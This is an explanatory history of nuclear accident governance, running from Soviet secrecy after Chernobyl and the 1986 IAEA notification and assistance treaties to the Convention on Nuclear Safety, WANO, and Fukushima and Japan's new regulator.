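The first reports to reach Moscow were wrong. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that on 26 April the energy ministry reported that the fire was out and staff were cooling the reactor, and health officials saw no need for an evacuation. A government commission flew to the site that day and found a much worse situation. On 27 April the authorities evacuated about 40,000 of the 45,000 people in Pripyat, the town next to the plant, but still told other countries nothing.

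By then the cloud had reached Sweden. Automatic monitoring stations recorded it on Sunday 27 April, but nobody read the measurements until the next morning. That Monday, workers who had crossed open ground set off the gate monitors at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the coast north of Stockholm. *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish radiation protection institute SSI, describes what followed. The institute heard about the alarm at around 10:00. Forsmark's managers suspected a leak at their own plant, sent away all but essential staff and spent four hours searching. Meanwhile, reports of raised radiation came from a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast, and from Finland and Denmark.

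At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which sampled the air to detect nuclear weapons tests. The mixture of radioactive substances on its Stockholm filter could only have come from a reactor. Weather data showed that the air had passed over Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics. By about 13:00 the Swedes could rule out their own reactors and had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

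American embassy cables in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986) describe the rest of the day. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about an accident, and their Soviet contacts said they had no information. At 17:30 Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, telephoned Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, to ask for help finding the site. At about 19:30 Swedish time, about 68 hours after the explosion, the Soviet Union announced that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and injured people (Christensen, 1986, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*).

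Sweden may not have forced Moscow to admit the accident, despite appearances. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo April 28 1986* (1986) contains notes of that day's meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In the notes, the party leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wants a statement published quickly, and nobody mentions Sweden. But Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador in Washington, remarked that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway, so the likelihood of being found out clearly mattered.

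Nobody at the meeting proposed warning the countries downwind, although the prime minister reported that the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested informing allies that had bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first.

Bad information can explain why the Soviet authorities said nothing on 26 April, but not why they were still silent on 27 April, when they were evacuating a town. Information also spread poorly within the country. In July, Gorbachev asked officials why he had first heard about the cloud from the Swedes, and the party leader of Belarus, the republic just north of the plant, said he had not received the early reports.

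### What the neighbours could not find out

The announcement gave other governments the accident's location but little else. They did not know how much radioactive material had escaped, or whether more was coming. The Swedish ambassador in Moscow submitted a long list of technical questions and got no answers. On 29 April a Soviet diplomat in Stockholm asked Sweden's nuclear inspectors how to put out a reactor fire, but could not describe the fire. The Swedes had never run a reactor like Chernobyl's, and suggested asking the British, who had fought the Windscale fire in 1957.

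The Soviet government's long silence led to rumours and made foreigners doubt its statements even when they were true. It announced two deaths, which was correct for the first day. UPI (1986) carried an unconfirmed report of more than 2,000, and American intelligence analysts called the official figure "preposterous".

Sweden's detailed emergency plans were for accidents at its own reactors and covered only 5 of its 24 counties, so SSI had to set limits for the whole country within days, using rules of thumb. It told farmers to keep cows indoors until tests had cleared their grass, and those in the last region got permission to graze them on 25 June. People in restricted regions were advised not to eat parsley, chives, nettles or morels. The limit for caesium, the main long-term contaminant, was 300 becquerels per kilogram of food (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Many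 reindeer in the worst-affected areas contained more than 30 times the limit, which threatened the livelihood of the Sami herders. Foreign tourists stayed away because newspapers abroad had exaggerated the danger.

Rain largely determined who was affected. Around the towns of Gävle and Sundsvall it left more than 100 times as much caesium as all past weapons tests had, but the far north received very little. SSI calculated that people in the most contaminated places could receive up to 4 millisieverts in 1986. The highest estimate for anyone living near Three Mile Island was 0.7 millisieverts, so some Swedes more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl may have received over five times that dose.

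The public found the advice confusing. SSI published its data as they arrived, then had to revise its early estimates, and different agencies reported in different units. Officials called the risk to individuals negligible but told farmers to keep their cows inside. Independent researchers said children should not play in sandpits, while SSI did not advise anyone to stay indoors. SSI received up to 2,000 calls a day, and drugstores sold more iodine pills although SSI kept saying nobody needed them. Still, SSI found that the limits different countries chose in those weeks agreed reasonably well, so the confusion probably came as much from poor explanation as from conflicting policies.

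A prompt Soviet warning would have given Sweden about a day to prepare and prevented the fruitless search at Forsmark, though rain would still have brought down fallout and reindeer would still have been contaminated. Regular reports from the plant would have been more useful, because the release rose again in early May and a second cloud reached southern Sweden around 9 May. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed on two treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance.

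### Openness in Vienna, with one omission

Soviet policy changed unevenly. In early May, Radio Moscow still called the damage insignificant and the state news agency accused Washington of stirring up hysteria, but the government had also invited Blix to Moscow (The Christian Science Monitor, *Soviets*). Blix went there on 9 May, and the Soviet Union offered to share what it knew with the IAEA. Gorbachev spoke about the accident on television on 14 May.

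Experts from around the world met in Vienna from 25 to 29 August to hear the Soviet explanation. The delegation brought a 382-page report that described the positive void coefficient and listed planned changes to the reactors. This was a remarkable amount of detail from a government that had hidden the accident in April. But the report put most of the blame on the operators, and the delegation did not tell the meeting about the flaw in the control rods.

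On 3 July the head of the government commission, Boris Shcherbina, had already told the Politburo that the staff's mistakes were the main cause of the accident, but that the control rods could add to the power surge as they entered the core (National Security Archive, *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*, 1986). He called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" and proposed starting no new ones. An official from the ministry responsible for the design insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Admitting that it was unsafe would have been expensive, since RBMKs supplied about half of the country's nuclear electricity.

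The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote the first expert account within weeks, jointly with the Soviet team (*Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, 1986). This report, INSAG-1, closely followed the Soviet explanation and blamed the accident on an unlikely series of violations by the staff. INSAG's members had little other information. They could not check the plant's rules against its design, and they found the Soviet explanation plausible enough not to look for another.

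Western analysts soon found that when they modelled the accident with the Soviet data, the void coefficient often seemed too small to produce such a violent surge. They looked for an additional cause and identified the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. Two Soviet committees later re-examined the accident, and INSAG used their findings in its revised report of 1992, INSAG-7, whose account of the reactor appears above.

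### From operator error to safety culture

INSAG-7 withdrew several of the accusations. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorised the operators to switch off the emergency cooling, and doing so did not affect the accident. INSAG-1 had said that an automatic shutdown the operators disabled would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 said the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner, because it would have dropped the same faulty rods.

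They did not clear the operators, who had kept too few rods in the core and had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. A Soviet court had sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, to ten years in prison. He disputed even the new version. In Nuclear Engineering International he rejected the idea that the high flow had brought the water close to boiling at the bottom of the core.

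Perhaps the worst finding was that engineers at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania, had discovered the rod effect in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but nobody made them, apparently because engineers thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Chernobyl's director told the Politburo that he had never heard about a similar accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. As at Three Mile Island, people had understood the danger before the accident, but nobody had been responsible for acting on it.

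INSAG's members thought that "safety culture" was missing. They had introduced the term in 1986 and defined it more fully in 1991. A plant has a safety culture if everyone, above all its managers, treats safety as the first priority and national law and regulation support them. In the Soviet system, however, Chernobyl's director got double pay for meeting the electricity quota, and the regulator was too weak to resist demands for output.

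Safety culture is a vague idea that inspectors cannot test directly, and critics can always find a poor one after an accident. But the idea shifted attention from the night shift to the people who had designed the reactor, written its rules and decided what to reward. The Kemeny Commission had reached a similar view of Three Mile Island in 1979, and Blix wrote in the foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident.

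### Repairing and closing Soviet reactors

The Soviet Union kept its RBMKs and modified them. Engineers raised the proportion of fissile uranium in the fuel from 2 to 2.4 per cent and added fixed absorbers, which reduced the void coefficient but made the electricity more expensive. They also redesigned the control rods, sped up the emergency shutdown and added a control-room display showing the number of rods in the core. Staff now needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection. The engineers did not add full containment buildings. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports a CIA estimate that the Soviet programme would lose only four or five of the 35 reactors planned for 1986 to 1990 because of the accident.

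Western governments gained influence over these plants only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, agreed on a programme to make Soviet-type reactors safer, and the following year donors set up a fund for it at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Ukraine was still running Chernobyl's other reactors because it needed the power, though one had closed after a fire in 1991. In 1995 Ukraine signed an agreement with the G7 and the European Commission to shut the plant by 2000 in return for help with the costs. It closed the last reactor in December 2000, more than 14 years after the explosion.

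The European Union had more leverage, because several countries with old Soviet reactors wanted to join it. As a condition of membership, Lithuania agreed to close both RBMKs at Ignalina, which produced most of the country's electricity. Bulgaria closed four early pressurised-water reactors and Slovakia closed two. The EU helped pay to dismantle them. Russia was not applying for membership and kept its RBMKs. It has since retired the oldest, but several are still running.

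## The 1986 conventions on early notification and assistance

On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, the member states of the IAEA adopted two treaties in Vienna. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident makes early notification a legal duty. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets the terms on which states ask for help and give it. Treaties usually take years, but governments finished these in one summer because officials had already written much of the text and negotiators left out most of what they could not agree on.

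### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

Earlier attempts to organise help across borders had achieved little. The Nordic countries signed a mutual assistance agreement in 1963, and four years later the IAEA sent its members model agreements to copy. In 1986 the Nordic agreement was still the only one the agency had concluded with its members, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). Some European neighbours had agreed to give one another early warnings. France made such agreements with Switzerland in 1979 and with West Germany in 1981, except where the information was a military secret.

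In a 1982 IAEA survey, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help after a major radiation accident, according to the GAO (1985), the audit office of the US Congress. In the summer of 1982 the IAEA convened a group of experts, and the work they recommended produced two sets of non-binding guidelines.

The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered who directs a foreign team, who pays for it, and who is liable for any damage it causes. A country could adopt them all during an emergency without negotiating first. Using the guidelines did not oblige anyone to request, accept or give help.

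The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) dealt with warnings. A group that included Soviet representatives had met to work on them in May 1984. The group thought a state should report an event if radioactive material might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". It also offered a practical test based on the emergency planning zone around a nuclear plant, such as the ten-mile zone that the NRC required after Three Mile Island. If an accident led the plant to alert the local authorities, and its zone reached into another country, that country should be told at once.

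Sweden was far outside any such zone, so a Soviet government that applied only the practical test in April 1986 would have had no reason to notify the Swedish government. The experts had been thinking of plants near borders, and few people had planned for an accident that could contaminate reindeer across the Baltic.

### The proposals of May 1986

G7 leaders were meeting in Tokyo while the Chernobyl cloud was still over Europe. In their declaration of 5 May, reproduced in the G7 Information Centre's *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986), they criticised the Soviet Union for failing to provide prompt information and called for a convention on reporting accidents, starting from the IAEA guidelines, "with the least possible delay".

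The leaders also declared that nuclear power would remain an increasingly widely used source of energy. The Japan Times' *Japan downplayed Chernobyl concerns* (2017) describes diplomatic records showing that Japan, the host, had the words "radiation" and "concerns" removed from the draft to protect its own nuclear programme. A treaty about warnings suited governments in this position because it treated Soviet secrecy as the problem and set no requirements for their own reactors.

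Gorbachev made a similar proposal in his television speech of 14 May and set it out more fully in a letter to Blix (*Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, 1986). He asked for a system of notification, a mechanism for swift assistance, and one or more conventions to make them binding. He also wanted the IAEA to have a larger budget and to write safety recommendations for nuclear plants, with international checks "where appropriate" on whether states followed them. Governments took up notification and assistance that summer, but not the checks.

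On 21 May the IAEA's board asked Blix to convene government experts to draft two agreements that took account of the guidelines.

### Four weeks of drafting

Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August under a Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom. The record of their final session, in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), shows that the hardest question was whether states should have to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

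Most delegations wanted the notification treaty to cover every accident, whatever its source. The United States and the Soviet Union objected. The American expert argued that weapons accidents and tests were not hazardous enough to belong in the treaty, and cited national security. India's expert replied that if weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, the owners would have almost nothing to report and so no reason to refuse. He added that nobody was asking for military secrets, only for a warning.

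Until the day before the session ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. Then van Gorkom and the chairman of the working group found wording that both superpowers could accept. It became Article 3, a single sentence under which states "may notify" in the event of other nuclear accidents. The Soviet, American, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would do so voluntarily, and France, which had wanted the treaty to cover all accidents, agreed to the compromise.

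Several delegations accepted this but were openly disappointed. India's expert thought the meeting had been faint-hearted, and Spain's expert had earlier threatened to stay out of the treaty. Japan's expert hoped that states would treat the new article as a legal obligation, although its wording did not create one.

Funding was less contentious because neither treaty cost much. The American, Brazilian and Belgian experts all noted with approval, or insisted, that the IAEA would need no extra funds. The American expert recalled that his government had proposed something similar in 1981, when other countries were not ready for it. As with the NRC's action plan after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl created the political will for measures that officials had already worked out.

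The IAEA's members met in special session from 24 to 26 September 1986. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the session, reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear plants. A Hungarian delegate was sad that it had taken a major accident to reach agreement. A Belgian delegate suggested that the conventions could be a model for other dangerous industries, such as chemicals.

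### The Early Notification Convention

*1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) reproduces the full text of the treaty's 17 short articles.

Article 1 defines the accidents the treaty covers. They can involve any nuclear reactor "wherever located", plants that make or reprocess fuel, stores of radioactive waste, shipments of fuel, or radioactive sources used in medicine, farming, industry and research or to power satellites. Because reactors count wherever they are, the treaty applies to military ones, including those in submarines. The Swiss expert said that no earlier multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities.

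An accident at one of these places triggers the duty to notify only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and has crossed or could cross into another country. The release must also be one "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty takes this phrase from the 1985 guidelines but does not define it, and omits the practical test that accompanied it there. The government that has had the accident initially decides whether the release could be significant for its neighbours.

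The experts knew this was a weakness. The Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had just interpreted the same international radiation limits in very different ways. He had proposed a simpler trigger, under which a country would report any accident serious enough for it to protect its own population. Neighbours would gain time to prepare and could correct rumours, which would also help the reporting country's tourism and trade. The Dutch expert said the existing text already implied this trigger, but would have preferred to see it written down. Italy went further and wanted states to report significant releases even if the radiation stayed within their borders, because emergencies do not always develop as expected.

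The European Community adopted a trigger close to the Swiss one in December 1987. Its members must notify one another when they decide on widespread measures to protect the public in a radiological emergency.

Article 2 requires a state to notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", but the treaty sets no deadline in hours. The state must tell them the nature of the accident, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can contact the other countries directly or through the IAEA, which Article 4 requires to pass the warning on at once.

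Fuller information must follow promptly, and Article 5 specifies it in a list close to the one in the 1985 guidelines:

- the facility involved, and the assumed or established cause
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- radiation measurements relevant to other countries
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
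- how the release will probably develop

Swedish officials had tried to get much the same information from Moscow in late April. The state must update the data at intervals until the emergency ends, but it only has to send what is "then available" to it. It can also send information in confidence, which restricts what the recipient may do with it. Argentina's expert complained that the confidentiality provision had begun as a clause to stop countries from using the data for political or commercial ends.

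Article 6 requires a state that has provided such information to answer follow-up questions from affected countries, as far as reasonably practicable. Article 7 requires every party to name a contact point that can send and receive warnings at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list. This modest provision is perhaps one of the most useful, since Swedish diplomats in Moscow lacked such a contact in April 1986.

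Two further articles cover more than the emergency itself. Under Article 8, the IAEA can help a country plan a radiation monitoring system if the country has no nuclear plants and borders a nuclear state outside the treaty. Article 9 invites neighbours to make more detailed agreements of their own. Iran wanted Article 9 to mention joint emergency planning, arguing that a warning is of little use to people who have no plan, but gave way when the American expert objected.

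Under Article 11, if talks fail for a year, either side can take a dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has declared that it does not accept this. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists more than 35 parties that have made such declarations, including the United States, Russia, China and France.

The same list shows that the argument over Article 3 continued after 1986. India called the treaty defective when ratifying it in 1988, and said it was relying on the public assurances of the five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt and Sri Lanka also declared that they read the treaty in light of those assurances. When Britain joined in 1990, it repeated its promise that it "would in practice notify" others of a military accident with effects across borders. France's expert had said in Vienna that states implicitly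 kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their national security. If that is right, the exception could apply to a submarine reactor as well as a bomb.

### The Assistance Convention

Any party to the second treaty can ask for help, so a country like Sweden could request radiation experts after an accident at another country's reactor. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets out how a request works. The country states what it needs and sends the request to another state, the IAEA or another international organisation. Each state that receives the request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to refuse. A country can also ask others to take in people for medical treatment or temporary shelter. States are supposed to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment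 they could lend.

Under Article 3 of the Assistance Convention, the country that asks for help directs the whole operation on its territory, while the foreign team's own leader supervises its people and equipment. Under Article 6, the helpers must keep confidential information secret and try to coordinate with the host government before they publish anything about their work. These terms, most of which come from the 1984 guidelines, make it easier for a secretive government to let foreign teams in.

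Under Article 7, the country that offers help decides whether to charge for it, and should consider the needs of poorer countries and of countries without nuclear plants, as well as where the accident began. Luxembourg's expert objected that a state could cause an accident and then bill its victim for helping to clean up, which the treaty does not rule out. Luxembourg had no reactors, but France was building one of the largest nuclear plants in the world near their shared border.

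The most contested terms protect the helpers. Article 8 gives foreign personnel immunity from arrest and prosecution for what they do in the course of their duties, and exempts them and their equipment from taxes. Article 10 bars the host country from suing the helpers for deaths or damage they cause. The host must also deal with claims from anyone else and pay compensation for injured team members or lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Argentina's expert thought this one-sided, because a country already struggling with a disaster would also carry the risk of its rescuers' mistakes.

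But the argument for these protections is strong. Few governments would send helicopter crews or surgeons into a contaminated area if they could face lawsuits afterwards, and the American expert said that accepting the two articles in full would make it easier for the United States to offer help. The treaty lets states opt out of either article when they join. That kept more countries in, but it means that some of the questions the treaty had settled have to be settled again during an emergency.

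### What the treaties leave out

Neither convention deals with preventing accidents. They set no safety standards for reactors and give the IAEA no power to inspect a plant or to investigate an accident that a government denies. They impose no penalty on a state that hides an accident. A state that needs help does not have to ask for it or accept it, even if neighbours downwind want it to.

The treaties also give countries no right to compensation when fallout reaches them. Austria's expert called this a particularly urgent gap. The Soviet Union had joined none of the international agreements on nuclear liability, and it paid nothing to the farmers and herders of western Europe.

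States could join these treaties quickly. The notification treaty needed only three consents to enter into force. Denmark, Norway and Czechoslovakia gave theirs by signing on the day it opened for signature, so it took effect on 27 October 1986. The Soviet Union ratified it that December, and the United States did so in 1988. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* counts 136 parties, including four international organisations and every country on its list of states with operating nuclear power plants. North Korea, which has since tested nuclear weapons, signed but did not ratify, though it promised to apply the treaty provisionally. The Assistance Convention entered into force on 26 February 1987 and has about 130 parties.

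### How the duty has worked since

The Assistance Convention had its first test in Brazil in September 1987, when scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. People passed the glowing caesium inside it from hand to hand, and four died within weeks. Brazil had signed the convention but not yet ratified it. It asked for help under the convention anyway, and foreign doctors and radiation specialists came. The IAEA has since built a standing register of national teams and equipment, and most of the requests it handles concern lost or stolen radioactive sources. Accidents with these sources are often deadly, but they rarely embarrass a government enough for it to refuse help.

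Notification has a more mixed record. In 1998 a steelworks near Algeciras in southern Spain melted a caesium source hidden in scrap metal. Monitoring stations in France, Switzerland, Italy and Germany recorded caesium levels in the air up to about 1,000 times normal, though still far too low to harm anyone. Spain's regulator learned of the accident only about ten days after it happened. A government cannot warn others about an accident it does not know of, and the treaty does not oblige states to make companies report accidents to them.

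Slovenia made the opposite mistake in June 2008, when it alerted the whole European Union to a cooling water leak inside its Krško plant, although no radioactive material escaped. In their hurry, Slovenian officials told Austria the alert was an exercise. Austria complained about the mix-up, but Slovenia faced few consequences for warning everyone too early.

The hardest case came in late September and early October 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of splitting uranium with a half-life of about a year. They found almost nothing else with it. A damaged reactor would also have released iodine and caesium, so the source was more likely a plant that handled spent fuel or made radioactive materials. The IAEA asked its members for their measurements, and dozens replied, but none reported an accident.

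French radiation experts estimated the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels, about 0.01 per cent of the Soviet figure for Chernobyl. They used weather data to place the source between the Volga and the Urals. A large group of European scientists led by Olivier Masson later pooled more than 1,300 measurements and narrowed the location to the southern Urals. They thought the ruthenium might have escaped while workers were processing fairly fresh spent fuel, perhaps to make a radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. This suggested that the release came from Mayak, the complex where the Kyshtym accident happened in 1957.

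Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident at Mayak, although the Russian weather service published readings showing very high levels of ruthenium near the site. Officials suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA had found no record of one carrying ruthenium. An international commission set up by a Russian institute met in 2018 but did not agree on where the ruthenium came from.

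Nobody has proved that Mayak was the source, but even if it was, Russia may not have broken the treaty. Article 1 covers the plant because it is a fuel cycle facility, and material did cross borders. But the levels over Europe were harmless, and a government could argue in good faith that they had no "radiological safety significance" for any other state. The French experts noted that a release of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres. Under the Swiss proposal of 1986, a country that took such measures would have had to report the accident at once.

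The rest of the treaty did not help the countries that found the ruthenium. The duty to answer questions in Article 6 applies only to a state that has already provided information about an accident, so a state that has provided none does not have to answer. Because Russia had opted out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice in 1986, neither could hear a case without its consent. Countries learned far more from the network of monitoring stations than through the treaty, just as they had learned from the gate monitors at Forsmark in 1986. Argentina's expert had regretted in Vienna that the drafters dropped an article requiring affected states to share their measurements through the IAEA. European laboratories shared theirs in 2017 without any obligation.

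The convention therefore works well when a government is willing to report an accident and mainly needs to know whom to call and what to send. It has less effect on a government that wants to hide one. Monitoring makes a large release almost impossible to conceal for long, and the convention makes silence look worse. It may also give honest officials an argument for disclosure within their own government, although such influence leaves little evidence.

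### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Once the Soviet Union began to break up, Western governments became more worried about the safety of its reactors than about warnings of accidents. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, an IAEA conference in September 1991 declared that each country should be the main enforcer of safety at its own plants, but also opened the way to a treaty. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. More than 90 states have joined.

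The treaty applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. It commits each party to a licensing system and to a regulator separate from any body promoting nuclear power, a separation the United States had made in 1974. The operator bears the main responsibility for safety, and the preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility otherwise "rests with the State". The treaty relies on general principles instead of detailed technical standards.

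The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety gives states considerable discretion over old reactors. A party must make all reasonably practicable improvements to an unsafe plant. If the plant cannot be upgraded, the party must plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when it sets the date. Ukraine could have cited these considerations to defend its slow closure of Chernobyl.

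The main means of enforcement is peer review. At least every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the other parties read it and send written questions. The countries then meet in groups, where each presents its report and answers the questions, and a rapporteur sums up the discussion for a meeting of all the parties. The first of these meetings took place in 1999. Diplomats call the treaty an "incentive convention", meaning that it relies on governments wanting to look competent in front of one another.

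The review process has obvious weaknesses. Each government describes its own plants, no one inspects them to check its account, and the discussions are confidential. A poor review brings no penalty. Still, a regulator that must explain a delay to foreign colleagues every three years can use that as an argument with its own finance ministry, and many countries publish their reports and answers. Outsiders can't easily tell how many improvements would have happened without the reviews. An attempt after Fukushima to add firmer requirements for reactor design failed in 2015.

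### The operators' own association

Reactor owners also organised internationally after Chernobyl. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, modelled on the American institute INPO. Its first chairman was Walter Marshall, who had run Britain's state electricity company. Companies from both sides of the Cold War joined because they feared one another's accidents, the same fear that had united American owners ten years earlier.

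Early on, WANO arranged visits between Soviet-built and Western plants, whose staff had had very little contact with each other. Many Soviet engineers saw for the first time how a Western control room worked. WANO also collects reports of faults and sends them to all its members, so a warning like the one from Davis-Besse should now reach other plants. Since the early 1990s it has run plant reviews much like INPO's, with visiting teams that stay for several weeks.

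Almost every company that runs a commercial power reactor now belongs to WANO. Its reviewers see far more of a plant than diplomats do in the meetings of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because they watch people at work instead of reading a government's account. WANO keeps its findings secret, as INPO does, but in many countries it has no regulator as strong as the NRC to back it up. For years the reviews were voluntary, and some plants went a long time without one. TEPCO was already a member when the accident happened at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011.

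## Fukushima, 2011: a new regulator in Japan and a treaty left unamended

Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, about 220 kilometres north-east of Tokyo. All were boiling-water reactors, in which water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. On 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and the other three were shut down for inspection.

### The earthquake and the wave

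At 2:46 p.m. a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, but its diesel generators started and the cooling pumps kept working. About 50 minutes later a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant. TEPCO had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea.

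Sea water flooded the basements, where TEPCO had put most of the diesel generators, the switchboards and many of the batteries. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power, even for their instruments. Unit 3's batteries worked for another day and a half. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6, in a separate building on higher ground, survived the flood, and staff used it to cool Units 5 and 6.

Each running reactor had a backup system that could cool the core for a while without electric pumps. The one at Unit 1 stopped almost immediately because its valves closed when the control power failed. The operators, working by torchlight without instruments, thought for hours that the system was still running, and the fuel began to melt that evening. Cooling failed at Unit 3 on 13 March and at Unit 2 on 14 March, and both cores melted. Workers used car batteries to power the gauges and fire engines to pump in water.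 Fire engines can't force water into a vessel at high pressure, so the workers first had to let the steam out, which took hours without power.

As at Three Mile Island, the hot zirconium around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. This time the gas leaked out of the containments and exploded, destroying the upper part of the Unit 1 building on 12 March and the Unit 3 building on 14 March. On 15 March hydrogen that had flowed from Unit 3 through shared pipes wrecked the building of Unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel. Unit 2's containment also began leaking badly that day. The wind carried much of the release inland to the north-west, where rain and snow brought it down.

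The government ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave on the first evening, then extended the order to 10 kilometres the next morning and 20 kilometres by nightfall. In April it added Iitate, a village outside that zone that had received heavy fallout. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that about 160,000 people fled and some areas are still uninhabitable. Some evacuees moved into the path of the radioactive plume because officials did not give them forecasts from a computer system built to predict the plume's path.

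Dozens of patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during the hurried evacuation or soon after, some of them on buses. The United Nations committee that studies radiation has found no illness among residents that it can attribute to radiation. Japan has compensated the family of one plant worker who died of lung cancer. The evacuation therefore did residents far more measurable harm than the radiation did, although nobody knows what dose they would have received if they had stayed.

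### What parliament's commission found

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own investigators for the first time, with Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, as chairman. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* was harsher in its conclusions than the Kemeny Commission had been. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

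The collusion the commission described was mostly the regulator letting the companies it supervised decide which risks deserved a rule, rather than bribery. In the early 1990s, for example, officials considered whether plants should have to prepare for a long loss of all power, and asked the power companies to help write the justification for not requiring it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. It explained these measures to Japanese officials, who did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if they had.

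The warnings about tsunamis were more specific than the memorandum about Davis-Besse had been:

- In 2002 a government panel of earthquake researchers said that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima.
- By 2006 both TEPCO and the regulator knew that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power.
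- In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the panel's forecast to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Executives asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and built nothing in the meantime.
- On 7 March 2011, four days before the accident, TEPCO told the regulator about the calculation.

Japanese courts have disagreed about how much weight the 2008 forecast deserved. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. In 2025 an appeal court overturned that order, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on charges of criminal negligence. Judges who sided with the executives doubted that the forecast was reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant. That is a reasonable view of criminal guilt, but a regulator does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt to demand precautions, and TEPCO could have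 fitted watertight doors or moved some generators uphill without stopping the plant for years.

In the preface to the English edition, Kurokawa traced the accident to habits of Japanese culture such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that this explanation excuses the individuals who made the decisions. It also fits badly with the earlier accidents, since American and Soviet engineers had ignored warnings too. When the IAEA presented its own study, it said that some of the causes were not unique to Japan.

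### A regulator outside the industry ministry

In 2011 Japan's main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs. The Convention on Nuclear Safety required its parties to keep regulation separate from promotion.

The Diet passed a law to replace the agency in June 2012, shortly before its own commission reported. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened on 19 September. It has five commissioners, like the American NRC, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission describes it as an external bureau of the Environment Ministry, which separates it from the officials who promote nuclear power. Most of its first staff came from the old agency. To weaken their ties to the ministries that promote nuclear power, the law restricted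 transfers of NRA staff back to them.

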